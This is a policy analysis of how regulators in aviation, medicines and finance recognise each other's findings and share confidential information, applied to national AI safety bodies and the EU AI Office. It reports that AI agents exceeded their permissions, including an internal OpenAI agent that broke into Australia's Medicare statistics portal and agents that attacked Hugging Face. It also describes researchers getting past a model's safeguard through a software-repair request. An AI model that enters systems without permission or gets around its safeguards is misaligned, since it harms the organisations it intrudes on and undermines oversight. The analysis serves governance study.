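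Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects, according to The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*. The change would apply to Canadian and Brazilian designs too. Travel Weekly reports that he warned closer scrutiny would delay certification.

Europe kept the agreement, however. The FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page shows that a new revision of the procedures took effect in November 2023 and that the agencies amended it in June 2025. The FAA and EASA have agreed to rely more on each other for lower-risk projects so their staff can concentrate on innovative and riskier ones. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it requires someone to classify the risk correctly, and MCAS would have passed as low-risk on Boeing's original classification.

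### Recognition of medicines inside the EU

The EU's mutual recognition procedure for medicines counts as recognition, not just reliance, under the World Health Organization's (WHO) definitions, although it leaves a narrow right to object.

Suppose Portugal has approved a generic heart drug and the manufacturer wants to sell it in Denmark and Poland. Portugal has 90 days to prepare or update its assessment report. Denmark and Poland then have 90 days to accept it. They can refuse only if they see a potential serious risk to public health, and they must give detailed reasons. If Denmark objects, a coordination group of national authorities has 60 days to reach agreement. If the group fails, the case goes to the scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency, which normally has another 60 days to give an opinion. The European Commission then makes a decision that binds all three countries.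 If Poland agrees with Portugal, it can approve the drug without waiting for that decision.

Companies used to avoid arbitration by withdrawing their applications from countries that objected. The drug stayed on sale in the countries that had accepted it, and nobody settled whether the objection was right. A 2004 reform required the authorities to examine a serious objection even after a withdrawal.

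The procedure can also spread bad evidence. In 2014 French inspectors found that staff at GVK Biosciences, an Indian company that tested generic drugs on volunteers, had manipulated heart readings over several years. Authorities across Europe had approved medicines based on its studies. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of these medicines, although it had no evidence that any had harmed patients or failed to work. Because the approvals all relied on data from the same company, approval by more countries would not have exposed the problem. The French inspection exposed it, and Europe's shared system then extended the finding to the other countries.

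### Inspecting factories across the Atlantic

Medicines regulators in the EU and the United States have accepted something narrower. The two sides agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories after a three-year transition. The transition ended without the arrangement coming into operation, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not finished assessing the European inspectorates.

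The two sides tried again in 2014. FDA staff observed audits of national inspectorates in Europe, including how the auditors judged inspectors at work, and examined each country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules and inspection reports. The EU assessed the FDA in turn. In November 2017 the FDA began accepting inspections by eight European countries, and in July 2019 it added Slovakia, the last of the 28 countries then in the EU. This was 21 years after the original agreement and five years after the second round of assessment began.

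The FDA assessed each country separately, even though all of them applied the same EU manufacturing rules. It accepts only their inspections. If Italian inspectors find a factory satisfactory, the FDA can skip its own visit, but it still decides for itself whether to approve the drug. Either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory when it sees a reason to.

### Britain's International Recognition Procedure

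Britain has gone further by itself. Since January 2024 its medicines regulator, the MHRA, has run an International Recognition Procedure for drugs already approved in the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Switzerland or Singapore. There are two timetables:

| Route | Foreign approval | Time for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition A | Within the past two years, with no complicating features | 60 days |
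| Recognition B | Within the past ten years, including more complex products | 110 days |

Despite the name, this is closer to what WHO calls reliance. The company must supply the foreign regulator's full assessment reports, and the MHRA can ask questions or refuse approval. The arrangement is also one-sided, since the FDA does not have to act on a British approval. Most early applications appear to have relied on EU approvals, which suggests that the procedure has worked mainly where British and foreign rules were already very similar.

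WHO measures medicines regulators' laws, staff and performance against a common set of indicators, which helps other regulators decide whom to rely on. In 2023 it began publishing a list of authorities that meet its standards, starting with those of Switzerland, South Korea and Singapore.

### When acceptance was safe

All these arrangements depend on shared standards, but the MAX shows that standards are not enough. The joint review team found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, but that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. The team wrote that, as systems become more complex, complying with every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

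Audits of the foreign authority are more convincing when auditors watch its staff at work. The FDA did this before it accepted European inspections. EASA and the FAA mostly sampled each other's paperwork, which was unlikely to reveal that FAA engineers did not understand part of an aircraft. An authority with an excellent record can still lack the expertise to assess a particular new technology.

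A second authority with access to the underlying file, such as the MHRA, can question the first authority's reasoning. But the file may omit the problem or contain false data. Reviewers of the MAX needed Boeing's current design and the freedom to run their own simulator tests, and inspectors in the GVK case had to compare the laboratory's original records.

The right to refuse is most valuable when the authorities that have already approved a product are wrong. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain, because she wanted better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States. Under a recognition rule that put the burden of proof on the objector, Kelsey might have had to approve it, because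 the evidence of serious harm emerged only later.

### What AI testing lacks

AI has no binding minimum standard like Annex 8 on which countries could base recognition. National AI safety bodies have tested some models together, but they have not undergone anything like the FDA's five-year assessment of European inspectorates. These gaps can be fixed, but experience with medicines suggests that fixing them could take longer than several generations of models.

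The lack of a fixed product is a harder problem. A type certificate applies to a defined aircraft design, and the manufacturer needs approval to change the design. A drug approval specifies the ingredients, the dose and the manufacturing process. A frontier AI developer can retrain a model, change its hidden instructions, weaken a filter or connect the model to new tools without changing the name that customers see. If American officials test a model on Monday and the developer gives it access to a web browser on Thursday, a French authority that accepts Monday's verdict is accepting a finding about a different product. A usable finding would have to identify the exact version, safeguards and tools, and lapse when any of them changed enough to affect the result. Given what happened with MCAS, the developer should not be the only one to decide which changes are large enough.

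There is also no agreed safety test with a pass mark for AI models. To approve a generic drug, regulators commonly check that the body absorbs it to nearly the same extent as the original. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two must normally lie within 80% to 125%, so regulators in Lisbon and Copenhagen who look at the same study will usually agree on whether the drug passed. The result of testing whether a model will help with a cyber attack depends on the testers' skill, how long they try and which tools they give the model. If one team fails to get past the model's safeguards in a week, a more skilled team with a second week might succeed.

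Testers who find a danger can give another team their method to repeat. Without a fixed product and an agreed test, a host authority therefore has good reason to act quickly on a foreign finding of danger, but to treat a foreign finding of safety as only one piece of evidence.

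## What can supervisors tell each other, and what stops them?

A host authority can act quickly on a foreign finding of danger only if somebody tells it, and the law often forbids officials to do so. In Britain, for example, a financial regulator's employee who passes on confidential information about a firm commits a crime unless a specific provision permits the disclosure. Financial regulators have spent decades creating lawful ways to share such information, but AI law provides only some of them.

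### How confidential exchange works in finance

Four conditions usually apply when one financial regulator sends another a confidential file. The sender needs a legal gateway, which is a provision in its own law that allows disclosure to that kind of recipient for that purpose. The recipient's staff must have a secrecy duty about as strict as the sender's, so that the company stays protected when the file crosses a border. The recipient may use the file only for agreed purposes, and it needs the sender's consent before giving the file to anyone else. Without these limits, a company's answers to its supervisor could reach a foreign competitor, and companies would answer more cautiously.

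The largest arrangement of this kind is the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators. Under the memorandum, a regulator investigating fraud or insider dealing can ask a foreign counterpart for information, stating the facts, the purpose of the request and the laws that someone may have broken. The counterpart hands over what it has on file and, if necessary, uses its own powers to obtain bank records, identify the real owner of an account or question a witness.

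The counterpart can't refuse a request merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country. A similar rule for AI would help a host authority whose law is stricter than the home country's. But the counterpart can refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest", and a government could easily apply those words to its leading AI developer.

The memorandum is not legally binding, but regulators must qualify to sign it. An applicant must show which of its laws allow it to obtain and share each kind of information, and a team from other regulators checks the answers. If the applicant lacks a power, it can promise to seek new legislation and apply again later. IOSCO also pressed members to sign. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU* explains that a securities regulator must sign to become a full member. In 2013, when 97 of 125 eligible members had signed, Markets Media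 reported that those that had not signed lost votes and committee seats. IOSCO says there are now 131 signatories.

Mondo Visione counts 56 exchanges of information in 2003, and IOSCO counts 6,359 in 2024. The 2024 total, about 49 per signatory, includes exchanges under a newer version of the memorandum with wider powers. Regulators use the arrangement a lot, but these figures don't show how many requests went unanswered or how long replies took.

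A single multilateral agreement also saves a great deal of negotiation. Connecting every pair of 131 regulators would take 8,515 bilateral agreements. Even connecting ten AI safety bodies this way would take 45.

However, the memorandum is for enforcement, so a request normally begins with a suspected breach. When IOSCO reviewed the regulation of crypto-asset companies, it found that countries still made "relatively limited" use of existing channels and recommended considering cooperation beyond enforcement. AI supervisors would also need this broader cooperation, because they would often want information before anyone had broken a law.

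### The EU–UK memorandum on critical suppliers

In January 2026 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities and the British regulators announced an agreement on critical third parties, such as the large cloud companies. It covers incidents such as power outages and cyber-attacks, according to the Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding to strengthen oversight* (2026).

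The FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination of oversight* records that the EU authorities have assessed British secrecy rules as equivalent to their own. Senders label information red, amber, green or clear according to its sensitivity. A recipient needs written consent before giving red or amber information to an outsider, though in an emergency it can get consent by telephone and confirm it later. If its oversight work requires it, the recipient can pass information to certain public bodies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, without asking first, but it must tell the sender within 15 days.

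Each side also agrees to volunteer some information. The British regulators will tell the EU authorities when they appoint investigators to examine a supplier that both sides have designated. The EU authorities will tell the British regulators when such a supplier ignores a recommendation. Both will use "best endeavours" to warn each other promptly if a supplier suffers serious disruption or serious legal or financial difficulties, and to exchange incident reports. The FSB has finalised a common format for exchanging reports on operational incidents, which should make the reports easier to compare.

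EU officials can inspect a supplier's British premises only if the supplier consents and the British regulators don't object. If the regulators don't reply within 15 business days, the EU side may treat their silence as agreement, but the supplier can still refuse.

The commitments are strongest for suppliers that both sides have designated. For a supplier on only one list, each authority "may" share information but doesn't promise to try. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list, so the memorandum's main provisions don't yet cover them. Either side can refuse a request that is unduly burdensome or against its public interest, or withdraw from the memorandum with 30 days' notice.

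### What AI laws permit

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and classified information. It also allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with a foreign regulator if they have an arrangement with it that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A British or Japanese authority could therefore lawfully receive the AI Office's files, but only under such an arrangement. No arrangement for frontier models appears to be public.

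The AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The office may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report to the state's new AI office within 72 hours, starting in January 2027.

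*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is concerned about models that developers run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July were instances of such a model.

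The proposal is attractive because New York has already put its AI office inside a financial regulator. Other states could receive reports without building a secure system of their own. But even with a secure platform, a state with broad public-records laws might have to release a report that New York could keep confidential. The platform would also leave out foreign authorities.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) predicts that many governments will want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. The California and New York laws require reports that would interest those governments, but provide no dependable way to deliver them.

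### Agreements between AI safety bodies

The best-known agreement between AI safety bodies is the memorandum that Britain and the United States signed in 2024. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two governments promised to share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models. They also planned to exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

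A newer memorandum between the British AI Security Institute and its Australian counterpart covers emerging capabilities, testing methods, joint research and cyber risks, according to *Australia and U.K. Deepen AI Cybersecurity Partnership as Frontier Model Risks Accelerate*, a blog post by the vendor Captain Compliance. Britain and Canada agreed a partnership on AI safety in 2024, and later that year nine countries and the EU formed an international network of AI safety institutes to work on common testing methods.

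| | Securities memorandum | EU–UK supplier memorandum | UK–US announcement on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check of secrecy or legal powers | Other regulators check before signature | EU side assessed UK secrecy rules | Not mentioned |
| Limits on use | The stated purpose and related enforcement | The recipient's own functions | Not mentioned |
| Passing information on | Consent for any other purpose | Consent for sensitive material, with exceptions for listed bodies | Not mentioned |
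| Warning of incidents | General promise to volunteer useful information | Prompt warning of emergencies | Not mentioned |

The AI column is based on a press release, and the agreement itself may contain more. The omissions also matter less for the joint work these bodies first planned, because two teams can compare ways of testing a public model without exchanging anything the developer would want to hide. They need firmer terms if one team has tested an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, or learns that a developer's AI agent has broken into a system in the other country.

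### The Medicare breach, day by day

That second situation arose in June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than a public model was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and texts released on 23 November, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of the breach almost twelve weeks later.

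| Date in Australia | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing "billions" of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
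| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government's account becomes public |
| 6 October | Hearing on the breach |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the late notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays OpenAI's own account, the company wanted to finish its investigation first but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

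The AI Safety Institute learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI reported it to the Australian government.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the 29 days. The table below applies three existing deadlines to the breach, assuming that each covered it and that OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

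| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days saved | Who would receive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | New York's AI office |
| EU code of practice, 5 days | 17 August | 24 | EU AI Office |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

In practice, probably none of them would have helped. None of the three recipients is Australian, and New York's law was not yet in force. California's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. A quiet intrusion into a statistics portal is unlikely to qualify.

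Ordinary data-breach laws wouldn't have filled the gap, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and Services Australia didn't know about this one. A better rule would require a developer to tell the affected country directly, within about three days of discovering that its agent had entered a system without permission. OpenAI had a reason to wait, since early findings can be wrong. EU financial firms deal with this by sending an initial notice of a major technology incident, then fuller reports as they learn more.

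Developers would have to monitor their agents more closely during training and testing to shorten the 54 days before discovery. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack. An American authority could also have warned other governments about that attack in July and suggested that they check their logs for OpenAI's agents. Services Australia might still have missed the breach, because its systems had not detected it in June, but it would have had a reason to look.

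A named contact would have helped with the last nine days. OpenAI had staff in Australia, yet its security team wrote to an inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. The agency needed several days to confirm the flaw, and it told the Australian Signals Directorate before telling the AI Safety Institute. If OpenAI had written to the Directorate and the Institute at the start, they could have begun work while Services Australia was still confirming the flaw.

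### Trade secrets, classified results and hazardous details

Secrecy law doesn't appear to have caused the delay in the Medicare case, because OpenAI was free to describe its own agent's actions. Secrecy law would be a bigger obstacle to one government sending another its test results for an unreleased model. The results might contain trade secrets, classified information or instructions for causing harm, and each needs a different solution.

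A trade secret, such as an unpublished training method, is valuable to the developer because competitors don't have it. The financial rules protect such secrets well through secrecy duties, limits on use and a requirement for consent before onward sharing. The home authority can also leave out what the recipient doesn't need. A French supervisor deciding whether hospitals can safely use a model needs to know how it failed in testing, but not how the developer trained it. When a recipient does need such details, its officials could read them at the developer's office without taking a copy.

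Classified results belong to a government, so the developer's consent isn't enough to release them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, has worked with Anthropic to test how much information about nuclear weapons its models contain. To see the details, foreign officials would need security clearances and an agreement between their government and the United States. Britain and Australia already exchange intelligence with the United States, but many other countries that use the models have much less access. The testers could give those countries an unclassified summary that names the model, the type of danger and the recommended precaution, but the recipients would have to trust the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

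Hazardous details, such as a working method for evading a model's safeguards, are dangerous even if they are neither proprietary nor classified. A secrecy agreement lets a government punish a leak, but criminals would still have the method. The best protection is to give it to fewer people. Most authorities could receive only the test result, while one or two qualified laboratories received the full method so they could repeat the test. Wider disclosure could wait until the developer had fixed the weakness, as software companies often do with security flaws. When OpenAI reported the Medicare flaw, the portal was still online, so the email was itself somewhat hazardous, and a public tip-off inbox was a poor place to send it.

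Some information falls into all three categories. Testers could divide a report into a short finding for every affected authority, a confidential technical section, and a hazardous or classified annex for a few named people. A warning could then go out the same day, even if governments took months to agree on who could read the annex.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced that they had agreed to a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing called it AI.

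By November, the United States and China were still setting up a direct channel for communicating about AI. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an item from the Azerbaijani news outlet Report that cites the official text of a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, describes it as a way for each country to notify the other quickly of serious incidents involving its own models. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published before Trump and Xi were due to meet again on 18 and 19 November, the investor Stephen Wu asked how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. As of early December, there appears to be no public answer to either question.

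The channel could be useful without the elaborate terms that financial regulators need. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese power company's network, the US government could say that the intrusion was an accident and that the company had stopped the agent. The Chinese government might not believe this, but it would have an explanation before deciding whether to retaliate. Such a short message would not need to include trade secrets or test results.

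But American officials can send the message only if they know about the incident. With a delay like the one in the Medicare case, a Chinese operator could find the intruder in its network weeks before those officials learned of it.

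## What power do national AI safety bodies have over a developer based abroad?

Most national AI safety bodies cannot compel developers to cooperate. They test models because developers let them, and a developer in another country can decline. The US agency that tests OpenAI's models, for example, cannot order the company to report a runaway agent, so it may have nothing to pass on to Beijing. The main exception is the EU AI Office, which can demand documents from a developer based anywhere if it sells in Europe. However, its powers are clearest once a model is on the market, while some bodies with no powers test models weeks or months earlier.

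### Five bodies compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Body | Legal basis | Access to unreleased models | Power to demand information | Power to stop a release | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | By agreement | None | None | None |
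| US CAISI | Part of the Commerce Department, with no permanent statute | By agreement | None | None, though the department has used export controls | None |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | By agreement; a legal right is doubtful | Yes | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Part of a government-backed agency | By agreement | None; ministries can investigate and advise | None | None |
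| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Named in the AI Basic Act | By agreement | None; the science ministry can demand documents | None; the ministry can order a company to stop a breach | Ministry fines of up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |

The Korean fine is roughly $20,000, which a frontier AI developer would hardly notice. The ministry's power to order a company to stop a breach matters more, and the ministry can send the order to a foreign company's local representative.

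Voluntary access can give a safety body more useful information than a legal demand for documents would. CAISI said in its May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Some of the testing can take place in classified settings.

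But the developer can change the terms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by two former government AI advisers and a colleague, notes that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time. A developer that expected a bad result could offer less time or a weaker version of the model. CAISI's own position is also insecure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it still had no permanent legal standing in May, and draft legislation to provide it had not passed.

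Since August the United States has also had a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A British or Japanese official therefore can't look up what the American tests of a model involved.

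National safety bodies can test openly released models without the developer's help, because anyone can download them. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way in 2025. But it could not have stopped their release, and no authority can recall copies that people already have.

Few countries can make up for weak testing bodies with good arrangements elsewhere in government. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy risky models, or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The review used public information up to the end of August, so countries with confidential arrangements would look worse than they are.

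### The AI Office's first four months

Before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office could talk to developers but depended on their voluntary cooperation. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cyber security model, while Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times without discussing access to its own, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. In late July, both companies told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

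Since then the AI Office has been able to go through four steps:

1. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information.
2. If the answers are not good enough, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. It can order corrective measures, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.
4. It can fine the developer.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the same ceiling on fines for model providers as the table. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with $40 billion of worldwide turnover could be fined up to $1.2 billion.

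So far the AI Office appears to have used only the first step, requesting information. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler represents foreign providers in the EU, so he may have seen the letters. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

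Providers of models with systemic risk also got extra questions, so the AI Office must have a working list of these providers, although no official list is public.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered the summer's break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, says that the AI Office sent the requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

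No evaluation, corrective order or fine appears to be public yet. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and data protection cases have taken years. But Uuk reports that a group of researchers, campaigners and members of the European Parliament has urged EU leaders to be ready to use all the powers. The group also wants the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

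The AI Office also has to consider how Washington would react. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". Removing a leading model from the European market would also hurt the businesses that use it, much as forcing clearing out of London would have done.

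### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models, and the AI Act may not apply because it excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this exclusion makes it doubtful that the Commission has a general power to do so. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act, so incidents like these may not be covered. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question.

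The Commission might still succeed for two reasons. First, both companies already had other models on the European market, and a developer that can't contain a model in testing may also be failing to secure the ones it sells. The Commission could therefore ask about the same staff and security systems without claiming authority over the unreleased model. Second, the Act's preamble suggests that a developer's internal use of a model is exempt only if it does not affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into an outside organisation's computers could well affect those rights. However, a preamble only helps courts interpret a law and cannot override its articles.

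OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which covers risks during development, so the AI Office can judge their compliance against the commitments they made. Soares reports that Meta has not signed it. If the Commission loses the argument about testing, its power to investigate an accident inside an American laboratory will depend partly on whether the company signed the code.

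### The international network

The safety bodies have concentrated on making their tests comparable. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from a Washington think tank, describes the network that governments launched at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its first members were the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. The founding statement referred to a shared scientific understanding of AI safety, but included no specific goals or explanation of how members would work together. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which omits the word "safety" and describes its work fairly accurately.

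Members have run three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Models | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether the model invents facts when answering from a supplied text |
| Languages, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Agents, mid-2025 | Several open and closed models | Leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks |

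In the language exercise, the teams put the same questions to the same two models in different languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and compared human reviewers' verdicts on the answers with another AI model's. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers.

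This is useful to a country whose language developers neglect. But the teams largely divided the languages between them, so the exercise doesn't show whether differences in the results came from the models or the reviewers. If the answers in Kiswahili looked less safe than those in French, the model may have behaved worse in Kiswahili or the Kenyan reviewers may have been stricter. A better test would have reviewers from several countries judge the same answers in the same language.

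The agent exercise was more ambitious, because an agent takes many steps and can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a broken tool. Singapore led the work on information leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyber attacks. The participants were mainly studying how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models. None of the three exercises appears to have produced a published figure for how much two national teams' results differ when each tests the same frontier model using its own methods.

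### Two institutes test the same model

The closest thing to such a comparison came from outside the network's exercises. In December 2024 the British and American institutes published their joint tests of OpenAI's o1 model, which both had examined before its release. Each ran its own set of cyber security challenges:

| Institute | Challenges | o1 | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
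| US | 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK, at "apprentice" level | Part of a set of 47, mostly private | 36% | 46% |

o1 outperformed every earlier model in the American hacking tests but did worse than at least one of them in the British tests. If a third country had relied on only one institute, its conclusion about whether o1 was better at hacking than earlier models would have depended on which institute it chose.

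Neither institute need have made a mistake. They used different challenges and different software to connect the model to its tools, and the American gap of ten points amounted to only four challenges. The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge each time, a team that allows one attempt will usually see it fail, but over ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is:

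1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

Attackers can try as often as they like, so the second figure is often more relevant for a dangerous ability. A host authority that relied on either team's percentages would therefore need to know how many attempts they were based on.

The two teams were also well funded and worked closely together. They tested the same model at about the same time, with the developer's cooperation. I would expect larger differences between teams that had less contact or tested different versions. The evidence only weakly supports accepting another institute's overall score.

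### How Fable 5 went off and came back on

In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so one government's judgement took effect everywhere without any of this comparison. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier. According to Anthropic's account, reported by TechCentral, Amazon's researchers got around a safeguard by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that exploited them.

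IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* quotes the order's ban on use by foreign nationals, which applied even to Anthropic's own employees. Companies that sell software over the internet don't usually know their customers' nationalities, which may be why Anthropic shut the models down for Americans too.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends the order |
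| 26 June | It lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected American organisations |
| 30 June | It lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide |

The controls ended after private negotiations. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No American law sets a procedure for approving an AI model, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have published any test results.

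There also appears to be no public record that the US government warned other governments, such as those in London, Brussels or Tokyo, before the order or told them why it was lifting it. Host authorities therefore had no official account of the danger to check, and no basis for deciding whether the restored model was safer. By contrast, EASA at least had an American safety order to assess after the first 737 MAX crash. The wording of the June order would even have barred British testers, as foreign nationals, from using the models without American permission.

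The Commerce Department could have kept the details of the workaround secret and still told host authorities whether their hospitals and banks should expect to lose access for days or months.

The legal authority for the order is also uncertain. Export controls developed mainly for goods and technology that cross borders, and the episode raised questions about whether they can govern access to a model that stays on a company's own servers. The dispute ended so quickly that nobody appears to have tested this in court. The same pressure worked on OpenAI without an order. At the government's request, the company first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration approved. According to Gold, OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

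### An industry-funded standards body

The June episode led developers and officials to look for a more predictable procedure. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

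Under his plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day or so.

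Three days later Bloomberg reported, in an article that Claims Journal republished, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but the president had not seen it. Bloomberg could not say how the body would test models or who would pay for it.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, makes the most detailed case for a private body that would regulate frontier AI. He argues that it could pay AI engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress would never allow for civil servants. He also argues that it could write rules faster than an agency and that its board would be harder for a president to control. To prevent industry capture, he would give independent members a majority on the board and let the government supervisor impose a rule if the body failed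 to write one. He would build that supervisor around CAISI's expertise, not the SEC's.

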